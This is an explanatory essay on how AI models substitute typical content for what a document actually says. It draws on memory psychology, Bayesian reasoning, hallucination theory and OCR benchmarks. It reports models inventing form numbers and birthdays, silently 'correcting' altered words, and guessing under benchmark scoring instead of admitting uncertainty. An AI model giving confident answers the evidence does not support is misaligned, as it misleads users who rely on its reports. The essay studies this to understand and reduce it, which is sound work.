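# Plausible reconstruction: when AI models infer what a document says instead of reading it

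## What it means for a model to reconstruct a document instead of reading it

People increasingly use large language models, which are computer programs that generate text, to answer questions about documents such as contracts, medical records, scientific papers and company rules. Sometimes a model does plausible reconstruction, meaning that its answer matches what documents of that type usually contain but misses what this particular one contains. "Plausible reconstruction" is not a settled technical term, and researchers study parts of the problem under names such as "rewriting", "mirage" and "circumstantial inference". Whether it is a distinct kind of error remains an open question.

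In an invented example, a company's travel policy gives employees 17 days after a trip to claim expenses. Most such policies allow 30. An employee uploads the policy to two models and asks each how to claim. One answers that the deadline is 30 days. The other says to submit Form TR-4471, although the policy contains no form number. When the employee repeats the question, the second model names Form TR-2086, and then TE-310 when asked once more.

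Both answers are wrong, but "30 days" is a good guess about travel policies. Someone who had never seen this policy would guess 30 days for its deadline, but would not guess TR-4471.

*Plausible reconstruction* means claiming that a document says something that its genre, domain or title makes likely but the document itself doesn't support. *Arbitrary fabrication* means inventing content that neither the document nor its type makes likely, so the content tends to change from one run to the next. The same sentence can contain both. Expense policies often require a form, so "submit the form" may well be a reconstruction, while the digits after "TR" are fabricated.

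### Where the 30 comes from

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it uses all the text so far (the instructions, the policy, the question and any answer already written) to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the numbers used in this computation so that the model gets better at predicting the next token across an enormous body of writing.

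The token that follows "the deadline is" depends on both the policy and patterns the model learned in training, including that expense deadlines are very often 30 days. The model combines these influences into a single set of probabilities, and the finished answer doesn't show whether the deadline came mainly from the policy or from training.

The *prior* is the set of probabilities a model gives to possible contents before it takes the particular document into account. For a refund deadline, the prior might put most of the probability on 30 days, some on 14, 60 and 90, and almost none on 17. The *default* is the content the model would most probably give for this type of document if it could not see the document, which in this example is 30 days.

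This is also why one of the wrong answers holds still and the other does not. When the probabilities peak sharply at 30, picking by chance still yields 30 nearly every time. The digits of a form number have no such peak, so each run draws a different string. (If an operator turns the element of chance off, the invented form number may repeat as well. Instability is a common symptom of arbitrary fabrication and no more than that.)

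Both errors are commonly called *hallucination*, which broadly means fluent output that is false or that the supplied material does not support. Definitions differ on which of those two conditions matters. The opposite is *grounding*, which means that an answer depends on the supplied evidence, so different evidence would produce a different answer. Saying that a model "read" an answer from the page means that the answer depends on the page in this way, and does not imply that the model understood it.

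### Two tests

Editing a document can show whether a model read it or reconstructed it. If the deadline in the travel policy is changed from 17 to 45, a model that read the deadline will answer 45, while a model that reconstructed it will still answer 30. The new value has to differ from the default, because both models would answer 30 if the deadline were changed to 30. A change that makes a document's true content differ from the default is an *against-default edit*. The original policy already allows the same test, since its deadline of 17 differs from the default.

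A change in the answer counts only if the edit caused it. The form number also changes, but it does so whether or not anyone edits the policy.

When a model reconstructs a document instead of reading it, its errors cluster on one answer, called the default. A researcher can find the default by *evidence removal*, which means asking the same question without the document. Ordinary misreadings are more scattered, since a model might read 17 as 11 or 71, or take the number from the line below. Fabrications are scattered even more widely. The fraction of a model's errors that match the default is its *default-match share*.

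Either test can misclassify a single answer. Suppose the travel policy also requires employees to book flights 30 days ahead, and the model mistakenly gives that number as the refund deadline. The answer matches the default, and it would stay the same if the refund deadline were changed to 45 days, so both tests would suggest reconstruction. But the model took the number from the document, and its answer would change if the booking rule were changed to 21 days. An edit tests only whether the answer depends on the edited passage.

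A model can also give the right answer without using the document. Suppose an employee asks about the deadline in another company's policy, which does allow 30 days. The model that ignored the first policy can ignore this one too, answer "30 days", and be correct. If 80 companies in 100 use a 30-day deadline, a model that ignores every policy and answers "30 days" scores 80 per cent. All 20 of its mistakes are about companies with unusual deadlines, whose employees had the best reason to ask.

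Reconstructing a document instead of reading it is a failure even when the answer is correct. The source of a correct answer makes no difference to the employee with the 30-day policy. But the 80 successes seem to show that the model can be relied on to read policies, when they show only that most policies are alike.

### Seals, ghosts and an office without books

People reconstruct too, and psychologists studied this long before language models existed. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett ran his early experiments on perception and memory at Cambridge in the 1910s and collected them in his 1932 book *Remembering*.

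One of them closely resembles the travel policy example. As Wagoner (2015) recounts in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, Bartlett showed people pictures for between a fifteenth and a quarter of a second and asked what they had seen. One picture included a gate next to a sign with almost illegible writing. Many participants claimed to be able to read it, and 80 per cent saw a warning to trespassers. Others reported quite different letters, but with a similar meaning that was also typical of such signs, such as "keep off the grass".

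The more famous experiment used "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale that Bartlett chose because its events had no order that would be obvious to his educated English readers. Two young men go down to a river to hunt seals, and a war party in canoes invites them along. One declines, partly because he has no arrows. The other goes, hears during the fighting that he has been shot, feels nothing, and concludes that his companions are ghosts. He returns home and tells his story, and at sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies.

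Participants read the tale twice, wrote it down from memory about 15 minutes later, and then again at longer and longer intervals, in one case after ten years. Bartlett chose the spacing as a compromise because, as he explains in his chapter *Experiments on Remembering*, frequent retelling fixes the form of a story very quickly, while long gaps let it go on changing almost indefinitely.

The errors followed a pattern. Seal hunting became fishing, and by the second attempt more than half the participants had changed canoes to boats. The excuse about the arrows dropped out, and the place names changed and then disappeared. According to Wagoner, the largest changes came at the first attempt and set the form for all later ones. One participant's version after 20 hours, reprinted as *War of the Ghosts: sample recall*, begins with two men going fishing and later turns the enemy into the ghosts.

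Participants were sometimes aware that they were reinterpreting the story. One was puzzled by a man who was wounded and felt nothing, decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan, and then found the story easier to understand. But the participants who changed the seals to fish didn't notice they had done so.

In another experiment, Bartlett showed 20 people drawings of five military men for ten seconds each. Half an hour later he asked them questions about each face, some of which suggested details that the face did not have. Participants wrongly added details from outside the set about twice as often as they borrowed them from another face in it. The leading questions must have encouraged both kinds of error, so the ratio is more informative than the totals. It suggests that the errors came more from general knowledge than from confusing the faces with one another.

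The memory researcher Henry Roediger complained that Bartlett's *Remembering* contains no true experiments, since Bartlett never varied one factor while holding the others constant. Wagoner answers that the modern definition of an experiment came later, and that Bartlett printed whole reproductions so that readers could judge for themselves. That is a reasonable defence, but the studies still lack controls. For decades nobody managed to replicate the result. Then Bergman and Roediger, in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed the original procedure closely, testing people after 15 minutes, a week and six months. They found that the longer the delay, the larger the share of what people recalled was distorted.

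Bartlett's broad conclusion from his results, that remembering is "hardly ever really exact" (quoted in *What I remember*), is less well supported. *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) points out that Bartlett's own book has several examples of impressively detailed and accurate recall, and that neither his experiments nor his theory justifies calling memory inherently unreliable.

Bartlett explained this with the *schema*, organised knowledge of what a kind of thing usually contains, which people use to fill gaps in perception and memory. Brewer and Nakamura (1984), in *The Nature and Functions of Schemas*, found two versions of the idea in Bartlett's book. In the pure version, a new experience adjusts the schema and leaves no separate trace, so remembering an office means inferring what was in it from general knowledge of offices. In the partial version, some specific memories survive and the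 schema supplies the rest.

Brewer and Nakamura regard pure reconstruction theory as fatally flawed because it can explain how someone recalls that an office had a typewriter, but not how they recall that it was an Underwood. General knowledge of offices does not include the make. People do recall such details, so the theory is false for human memory, but it fairly describes a model that answers "30 days" for every travel policy. A model's correct answer is more informative when it contains a detail that the model was unlikely to guess. A model that correctly answers "17 days" has almost certainly used the document, whereas a correct "30 days" could have come from either the document or the model's prior.

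The office example comes from a real experiment. In 1981 Brewer and James Treyens had participants wait in a room that appeared to be an academic's office, and afterwards asked them what had been in it. Some recalled books and some recalled filing cabinets, though the room had neither. This is cleaner evidence of reconstruction than seals turning into fish, because a person retelling a story may simplify it or use an easier word, but paraphrase can't explain recalling books that weren't there. Like a travel policy with a 17-day deadline, an academic's office without books departs from the default, so a guess and an observation give different answers.

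By then the idea had already reached computing. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed in 1975 that machines should store knowledge in "frames", a kind of schema with slots for particular facts. When a slot receives no information from the environment, the frame fills it with a "default assignment". In Brewer and Nakamura's example, someone who has just left a room might report having seen the ceiling, even though recordings of their eye movements showed that they never looked up that far, and might remember plaster where there was acoustic tile. The psychologists David Rumelhart and Andrew Ortony refined the proposal in 1977 by giving each slot a distribution of possible defaults. This distribution is very nearly the prior described above, with the default at its peak.

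### Where the analogy stops

The people in these experiments used schemas to fill gaps in what they remembered or could see. Bartlett's participants no longer had the story in front of them, and Brewer and Treyens's had left the room. The people who saw a warning on the sign had only a fraction of a second to read writing they could barely make out. A model with the travel policy in its input has no comparable gap. The characters "17" are still there while it generates "30", so forgetting cannot explain the error. The human parallel is much closer when the document never arrived or arrived as a blurred scan.

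The motives do not carry over to models either. Bartlett thought that people make an "effort after meaning", connecting whatever is in front of them with something familiar, and that unfamiliar material makes them uneasy until they have explained it. He had grounds for this, because he recorded what his participants told him about their own thinking. But a 17-day deadline is not puzzling, and token-by-token prediction is enough to explain why a model writes "30 days" instead, without assuming that the model is uneasy.

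The terms also refer to different kinds of things. Bartlett took schemas to be real, unconscious structures in the mind. A model's default is defined only as the answer it would most probably give without the document, which anyone can find out by asking it. This definition does not depend on whether anything inside the model resembles a schema.

Schema theory is weakest at predicting when a detail that does not fit the schema will be lost and when it will be kept, which is what a theory of model errors would most need from it. Bartlett's participants often lost or altered such details, but sometimes kept them very well, and he remarked on the "curious preservation of the trivial, the odd, the disconnected". Brewer and Nakamura object that a schema theory must give a principled account of when each happens in order to explain anything. Someone might replace an unusual deadline with the usual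 one, or remember it because it is unusual, and Bartlett's version of the theory is compatible with both.

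## How expectations about a type of document turn into an answer

Bartlett's schema theory could not say in advance whether a reader would lose an unusual detail or keep it. Probability theory can, given two numbers: how common the detail is in documents of that type, and how strongly the page points to it. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(content | evidence) ∝ P(content) × P(evidence | content)

The bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(content) is the prior. P(evidence | content) is the *likelihood*, the probability that a document with that content would have produced the evidence at hand. The *posterior* probability of each possible content is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products for all possible contents, so the posteriors add up to 1.

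### A faint scan, a clear scan and no scan

Suppose that 60 per cent of travel policies give employees 30 days to claim expenses, 25 per cent give 14, 1 per cent give 17, and the other 14 per cent give something else. A model receives a faint scan of a policy that gives 17. The 1 is legible, but the second digit is a smudge that looks more like a 7 than a 4. A page with "17" would produce such a scan with probability 0.5, a page with "14" with probability 0.1, and a page with any other number with probability 0.005. The table shows how probable each number is given this scan, and given a clear one.

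| Deadline | Prior | Likelihood, faint scan | Posterior, faint scan | Likelihood, clear scan | Posterior, clear scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.60 | 0.005 | 8.9% | 0.0001 | 0.6% |
| 14 days | 0.25 | 0.1 | 74.2% | 0.001 | 2.7% |
| 17 days | 0.01 | 0.5 | 14.8% | 0.9 | 96.5% |
| Other | 0.14 | 0.005 | 2.1% | 0.0001 | 0.2% |

The faint scan favours 17 over 14 by five to one, but 14 is still the most probable answer, at about 74 per cent, because it was 25 times as common as 17 to begin with. The evidence reduces that ratio to five to one. The clear scan favours 17 over 14 by 900 to one, which is enough to outweigh the prior and make 17 the most probable answer, at about 97 per cent. With no scan, there is no evidence to distinguish the deadlines, so the posterior equals the prior and the answer is 30.

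The error on the faint scan therefore differs from the default answer, so the default-match share would not count it, even though the prior mainly caused it. When the evidence is poor rather than absent, that measure undercounts the errors that expectations cause.

An answer of 14 days is sensible, because about 74 in 100 of the policies that would produce a scan like this one do give 14 days. But it is wrong to state "the policy gives 14 days" without adding that the number is hard to make out. Answering 30 from the clear scan can't be justified in the same way.

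Psychologists developed this kind of model to explain human memory. According to the review *Interaction between categorical knowledge and episodic memory across domains*, Huttenlocher and colleagues described recall as a weighted average of a memory trace and knowledge of the category. Hemmer and Steyvers (2009) later treated what a person retains of an object as a noisy sample centred on its true value, and used Bayes' rule to combine that sample with a prior. In this model, a person will remember a large apple as closer to the usual size than it was, and the shift will be larger when the memory is noisier.

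*Towards a Generalized Bayesian Model of Reconstructive Memory* describes a prior with two levels, one for apples and one for fruit in general. People who knew apples well relied more on the first, and people who didn't relied more on the second. A language model might likewise have one set of expectations about a famous company's travel policy and another about travel policies in general. But deadlines mostly can't be blended the way sizes can. When people misremember an apple's size, their answer falls between its real size and the typical size, whereas a model choosing between deadlines of 17 and 30 has no reason to answer 23.

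### What training leaves open

Training pushes a language model towards Bayes' rule indirectly, by reducing a number called the *loss*, even though nobody programs the rule in. For each training example, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true probabilities given everything in the input, which are the posterior probabilities that Bayes' rule would give.

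Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, work this out for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Let Q be a question, V the image it is about and A the correct answer. H(A|Q) is the *entropy* of the answer given the question alone, meaning the average uncertainty that remains, and H(A|Q,V) is the uncertainty that remains once the image is known too. The difference between them is the *conditional mutual information*:

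I(A;V|Q) = H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V)

I(A;V|Q) measures how much someone who already has the question can learn about the answer from the image. The first proposition is that the best model that ignores images has an average loss exactly I(A;V|Q) higher than the best model that can use them. A model given both the question and the image does best by matching the true probabilities of the answers given both, which leaves a loss of H(A|Q,V). The lowest loss possible with the question alone is H(A|Q), and the difference between the two losses is I(A;V|Q).

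The proof does not require V to be a picture, so V can be the travel policy. Suppose every policy in a training set is legible, and 99 in 100 give 30 days while one gives 45. A model that ignores the policies and assigns 99 per cent probability to 30 has an average loss about 0.08 bits per question higher than one that reads them, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. If the policies were split evenly between 30 and 45, ignoring them would add a full bit to the average loss. The loss on the one unusual policy is 6.6 bits, but that policy comes up only once in 100 examples, and training reduces the average loss.

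Ahmed and colleagues measure grounding by how much a model's answer probabilities change when the original image is replaced with another that fits the same question. They call a model a "mirage solution" if it has zero grounding but its loss is within a small margin of the minimum. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that a model that ignores the image is in the "optimal set" of the standard loss. By their own proposition, this is strictly true only if the image adds no information about the answer beyond what the question provides (I(A;V|Q) = 0). If the image adds any information, reading it lowers the loss, so training permits guessing only in the sense that this reduction can be tiny.

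How little an image adds to what the question already reveals about the answer, written I(A;V|Q), depends on the material. Across ten domains, from chest X-rays to documents and video frames, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image for 46.1 per cent of the questions. That figure includes a good deal of luck, because a correct answer from any one of the five models was enough. The accuracy gained from having the image is more informative, and it ranged from 1.2 percentage points in one domain to 77.3 in another. The researchers point out that neither measure is an estimate of I(A;V|Q). They suspect that training then pushes models towards ignoring the image, because the language part starts out well trained and can explain most answers before the visual part has learned much. Their proposition doesn't depend on this hypothesis.

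Their second proposition is about missing or mismatched images. Ordinary training sets contain no such examples, so the loss is the same whatever the model does with them. It could refuse, describe a giraffe or answer as usual. To predict which, the researchers add an assumption: that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that its training data make likely for the question. In symbols,

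p(a | q, ∅) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv ≈ p(a | q, v⋆)

Here p(a | q, ∅) is the probability the model gives answer a to question q with no image, p(a | q, v) is the same probability with image v, and p̂(v | q) is how likely image v is for that question, based on the training data. The integral averages the model's answer probabilities over all possible images, weighted by how likely each image is. The last step approximates this average with the answer probability for v⋆, the single most likely image.

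For the travel policy, averaging gives 30 days a probability of 60 per cent, as in the no-scan case. The last step is less safe because its approximation works only when one kind of document dominates. Suppose one company in five uses the most popular template, which gives 14 days, while the 60 per cent of companies that give 30 days all word their policies differently. The most likely single document then has a 14-day deadline, but the average over documents still favours 30.

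The loss doesn't force a model to average, so the assumption has to be judged by how well it predicts what models do. It suggests why invented medical images should tend to show findings, because people ask about scans that show something. It also suggests adding blank and mismatched images to the training data, with refusal as the correct answer. When the researchers did this, invented descriptions became much rarer.

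The review *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* covers tools that extract facts from medical papers. It reports that models tuned on randomised controlled trials still supplied the details expected of a trial when given papers that were not trials. Their tuning data had never included a paper for which the right response was that there was nothing to extract.

### Birthdays and deadlines

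The best-known mathematical theory of hallucination deals with a different kind of guess. In 2024 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that, under certain assumptions, a language model with well-calibrated probabilities must hallucinate at roughly the rate of the "missing mass". As Das and Srivastava (2026) restate the framework in *Innovation*, an unknown source produces true statements, each with its own frequency, and the training data are a sample from it. The missing mass is the total frequency of the true statements that the sample does not include. A calibrated model must give about that much probability to statements it has not seen, and since false statements vastly outnumber true ones, nearly all of that probability goes to false ones.

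Kalai and Vempala's proof assumes "regular facts", meaning that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays, since knowing a million of them doesn't help you guess the next, but badly wrong for expense deadlines, where 30 days is much more likely than 17. Their theorem therefore applies to arbitrary fabrication, where the prior is flat, while plausible reconstruction occurs when the assumption fails. The original framework also doesn't include a prompt, so it can't represent a model misreading a document.

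*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to include prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". In the paper's example of fabrication, the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong. The dates varied for the same reason as the invented form numbers.

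*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) builds on the idea that producing valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from invalid text. A model that can't tell a true birthday from a false one will also generate false ones. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model trained only to predict the next word will get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which appear many times in the data.

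The same paper contrasts arbitrary facts with recurring regularities such as spelling and grammar, which models learn with few errors. An unusual deadline has features of both. The number 17 is an arbitrary fact about one company, but it appears in a part of the document that usually follows a strong pattern. A model that has learned this pattern perfectly will therefore be wrong about this company.

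### When a guess pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages them from saying when they are unsure, for example about a deadline. Most popular benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". Guessing is therefore the better strategy however unsure the model is, because a guess might be correct and wrong answers aren't penalized. Developers choose data, methods and finished models based partly on these scores. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

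They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50 per cent for a penalty of 1 and 75 per cent for a penalty of 3.

In the travel policy example, "30 days" has a 60 per cent chance of being right with no scan at all, so guessing it still raises the expected score under a penalty of 1. On the faint scan, "14 days" has a 74 per cent chance, and guessing it only just lowers the expected score under a penalty of 3. A random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance, so a penalty of less than one hundredth of a point is enough to make guessing lower the expected score. Modest penalties would therefore remove most arbitrary fabrication but leave a lot of plausible reconstruction, because reconstruction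 is often right.

The researchers also tested how scoring affects a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. On SimpleQA without a stated penalty, the safeguard reduced wrong answers in all four models but also lowered accuracy (from 71 to 61 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro), so a developer watching accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the scores. Stating the rule alone did not make the models cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by declining every question.

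It is less clear how much of the problem comes from scoring. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A blog post, *Paper close reading*, repeated the birthday question on newer models and found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both admitted they did not know. DeepSeek's default model again invented three dates, but declined once the prompt explicitly offered that option. The post's author asks why, if optimising for benchmarks causes guessing, the leading models have come to hallucinate less while their benchmark scores kept rising. The post also raises a cause that the incentive argument leaves out, which is that the people and programs grading answers during training may not know the truth and may reward whatever looks right. This worry applies especially to documents, because a grader who doesn't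 open the travel policy will probably accept "30 days" and might well query "17".

A reward for guessing explains only what a model does when it can't tell what the policy says. A model with a clear copy would score higher by reading it than by guessing.

### When the decisive fact is in the prompt

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) examine the harder case, in which the prompt contains the information the model needs but the model still gives the usual answer. In one example, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

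They explain this with a "key-task" model. A *key* is a feature of the prompt that stands out, such as "50 metres" or "car wash", and a *task* is the kind of problem associated with it, such as choosing how to cover a short distance. The model's answer is a weighted mixture over pairs of keys and tasks:

P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z; k, t)

Here z is the prompt, y an answer, k a key and t a task, and the sum runs over every pair of key and task. Each pair has a prior set by how often it appeared in training. "50 metres" goes with walking so often that this pair can outweigh the rarer one that leads to the correct answer. Their main theorem is that the odds of the wrong answer against the right one are then at least roughly the ratio of the two priors, multiplied by how strongly each pair leads to its answer.

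To reach this result, they assume that once the prompt has brought up two competing keys, nothing else in it shifts the odds between them. (They make a matching assumption about tasks.) In Bayes' rule, this means the likelihoods are equal. Under this assumption, even a prompt full of evidence is no more help in choosing between the keys than having no scan.

TrapQA, the benchmark built to test the theory, has two parts. The larger part has 2,925 questions, each based on a pair of scientists with very similar biographies. For each pair, Google's Gemini model wrote a description that fits both except for a final fact that rules one out. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs lectures and was a foreign member of the Royal Society but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and offers Edward Witten and Albert Einstein as possible answers. The models tested had no web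 access, so they had to supply the facts about each person themselves. Error rates ranged from 2.50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.23 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning, though Gemini's score is hard to compare with the others because Gemini helped write the questions.

The researchers also asked about the deciding facts separately, for example whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its low reasoning setting got both of these probes right for 76 per cent of the questions, yet it chose the wrong scientist in 19 per cent of those cases. These mistakes made up 61 per cent of all its errors. No model got both probes wrong in more than 5.5 per cent of its errors. The probes must overstate what the models know, because a yes-or-no question is easy to get right by luck, but ignorance alone is still a poor explanation for errors like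 these.

The evidence gives less support to the assumption that nothing in the prompt shifts the odds. If that were true, a model would give the same name whether the last sentence ruled out Einstein or Witten, and would get one version of the question wrong. A model that always picked the more famous scientist would have failed 61.3 per cent of the questions. Every model did far better, so the last sentence usually affects the answer. When the researchers put both scientists' full profiles in the prompt, the highest error rate fell to 3.38 per cent and six of the eight model settings made no errors. More reasoning also helped, cutting Claude's error rate from 23.9 to 6.2 per cent, perhaps because a model that writes out the relevant facts supplies part of the profile itself.

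In all eight settings, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. For Claude on low reasoning, the error rate was 17 per cent on these questions and 34 per cent on the others. This is harder to reconcile with the theory that frequency in training creates the shortcut, which predicts more errors on these questions. Hu and colleagues reply that the shortcut is a link between a person and a particular award or institution, rather than fame itself. That may be right, but they had no access to the training data and couldn't count those links. Their results suggest a simpler reason. Models did worse when they missed the fact that rules out the wrong scientist than when they missed the fact about the right one, and facts about famous people are easier to recall.

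They present the assumption as a simplification suited to keys that rarely appeared together in training, and they accept that context can matter in other cases. But nobody outside the companies can check which keys appeared together. If a wrong answer is the only sign that a question involves keys that rarely appeared together, the theory can't predict errors.

An appendix to their paper has a better version, in which the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of each pair by up to some factor B, so evidence can shift the odds by at most B². The shortcut is certain to dominate if its prior advantage is greater than B². This is the general form of the travel policy calculation. On the faint scan, the evidence shifts the odds between 14 and 17 by a factor of 5, which is less than the prior advantage of 25, so 14 remains more likely. On the clear scan, the evidence shifts the odds by a factor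 of 900, which is more than the prior advantage, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The smaller part of TrapQA comes closer to reading a document, because the prompt includes the constraint that determines the answer. Its 500 everyday questions each offer two options, one of them tempting and wrong. In one, an employee documenting a toll error for payroll must decide whether to send the original receipt or a copy. The employee should send a copy, because payroll scans receipts and the toll agency gives refunds only for the original. One of the models chose the original, which is what expense departments often want. Gemini got 3.6 per cent of these questions wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8 per cent, Claude 16.2 per cent and DeepSeek 36.4 per cent. These rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the questions to be traps, and newer models have since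 replaced all four. The results do show that models can give the usual answer even when the prompt contains the fact that makes it wrong.

By Bayes' rule, the model should answer 17, because the clear scan of the travel policy favours 17 over 30 by 9,000 to one and the prior favours 30 by only 60 to one. If a model answers 30, either its prior favours 30 far more strongly than the real spread of deadlines justifies, or the evidence counts for less than 60 to one by the time the model produces its answer. The answer alone doesn't show which explanation is right. To tell them apart, researchers have followed the computation layer by layer while a model transcribes a page.

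## When models replace text that is on the page

A vision-language model transcribes a page the same way it answers a question, one token at a time. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (Liu, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. A visual encoder divides the image into small patches and turns each one into a list of numbers, and a second component converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the patches and the instruction together as input. When it reaches the deadline in a scanned travel policy, the patches that show "17" influence the next token, but so do the words it has just written, such as "must claim expenses within".

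Older programs for optical character recognition (OCR), such as Tesseract, convert the shapes on a line into characters much more directly. Some use a little knowledge of the language to settle doubtful letters, but they contain no language model that can continue a text by itself. In an example from *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), PaddleOCR-v5, a program of the older type, and the vision-language models DeepSeek-OCR and Qwen2.5-VL all transcribed ordinary text perfectly. On random text, PaddleOCR-v5 still got most of the words right, while the other two got hardly any.

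### Scrambled words in clear print

An ordinary page is a poor test of whether a model reads, because the printed word is usually the expected one. For *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) built FaithC4, a benchmark of pages edited to differ from what a model would expect. They took 1,455 single pages of web text (500 English, 500 Chinese and 455 Korean), altered about 5 per cent of the characters and rendered the result in clear print. A correct transcription reproduces the altered text. One version of each English page had words with their inner letters shuffled, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". Another had words made of random letters ("xkpmewqi"), and a third had letters swapped for similar-looking ones ("stsndord").

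They ran 15 systems on these pages: eight general-purpose vision-language models, five models that specialise in OCR, and the older programs Tesseract and docTR. They asked the general-purpose models to extract all the text and did not mention errors. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words on the page. On the English pages, the alterations raised this rate by at most 0.72 percentage points for the older programs, by 0.1 to 3.4 points for the specialised models and by up to 6.9 points for the general-purpose models. Gemini-3-Flash was the exception among the general-purpose models, with a rise of at most 0.23 points.

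Models might make errors on shuffled English words just because those words are harder to read, so Lee and colleagues sorted the errors into four groups. A "rewritten" word matches the original, such as "sdanartd" turned back into "standard". A "close" error is within two character changes of the shuffled word and looks like an ordinary misreading. A "moderate" error keeps at least half of the shuffled word's characters, and a "wrong" one resembles neither version. The share of errors that are "rewritten" is a default-match share, with the original word as the default.

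| System | Altered words transcribed wrongly | Share of those errors that restore the original | Altered words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.0% | 27% | 0.8% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | 2.0% | 54% | 1.1% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.8% | 59% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.4% | 46% | 4.8% |

The 59 per cent for olmOCR-2-7B is a share of its errors. Lee and colleagues sometimes write as if such figures were shares of all altered words, which would make the problem look about 20 times worse for this model. It copied more than 95 per cent of altered words correctly and restored about 3 per cent (the last column multiplies the two before it). A page had about 44 shuffled words, so the model made roughly one silent correction per page. A spot check could miss these corrections, but they are frequent enough to matter in a contract.

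Lee and colleagues attribute the ranking of the three types of system to the strength of their language priors. *LinguDistill* (2026) provides some direct support for this. It describes a way to restore language ability that a model lost when its developers added vision. The resulting model failed on 11 of 50 items of meaningless text, against 4 for the comparison model, and tended to turn non-words into real ones. But a strong prior can't be sufficient, because Gemini-3-Flash is a capable language model and restored nothing. By Bayes' rule, enough evidence from the page can outweigh a strong prior.

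The alterations also caused errors on unaltered words. When other words on the page were shuffled, Qwen3.5-4B's error rate on untouched words rose from 0.35 to 2.18 per cent. Untouched words far outnumber shuffled ones, so this comes to about 12 errors per page on untouched words, compared with one or two on shuffled words. The rate for Qwen3-VL-4B rose sevenfold, while Tesseract's rose only from 0.40 to 0.57 per cent. Lee and colleagues suspect that these errors and the rewriting have a common mechanism, because models that make more of these errors also tend to rewrite more. But rewriting does not easily explain errors on untouched words, because those words are already the expected ones, and a model that restored the expected word would get them right.

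### What happens inside one model

Lee and colleagues tested where rewriting starts by highlighting one word on each of 500 English pages and asking Qwen3-VL-4B what the word was, with and without the alterations. The model gave the original word for 4.9 per cent of shuffled words and 6.0 per cent of words with lookalike letters. It never did so for words made of random letters, which contain no recognisable word to restore.

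They measured two things as the model worked. The first was attention, the weight the model gives to each part of the input. In one early layer and one late layer, the patches showing the highlighted word got about twice as much attention when its letters were shuffled. The second was how closely the model's internal representation of the altered word (the numbers it passes from layer to layer) matched its representation of the original. The two were almost identical for the first third of the layers and then diverged. Of the 20 shuffled words that the model restored, 19 were in the quarter of cases where the two representations differed least at the last layer, and none were in the half where they differed most.

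The attention result makes it unlikely that the model just skips altered words. Lee and colleagues also conclude that rewriting happens because the model's representation barely changes when a word is altered. That conclusion is less secure, because the last layer determines the next token. If the model is about to write "standard" for both the printed "standard" and the printed "sdanartd", its last-layer numbers ought to be similar in the two cases. The similarity could therefore reflect the model's choice of word rather than explain it. The finding also rests on 20 words and one small model, so it leaves open whether the prior is too strong or the evidence fades as it passes through the model.

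In some of its other mistakes, the model gave text from elsewhere on the page. In an article about disruptive innovation, the highlighted word was "Leonardo", but the model answered "innovation" under all three alterations. Such an answer is stable and fits the document, but the model took it from the document's own text.

### Signs and their surroundings

A sign's surroundings, as well as its letters, suggest which word is on it. When Liu and colleagues edited photographs so that "MOTEL" became "MMOTEL" and "PULL" became "PULLa", models still answered with the original words. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *When VLMs Trust Context*, using 781 generated scenes. Each scene contained a misspelt word and a clue to the correct one, such as "dolphiin" beside a dolphin. They drew a red box around the word and asked 15 models to return only the text inside it.

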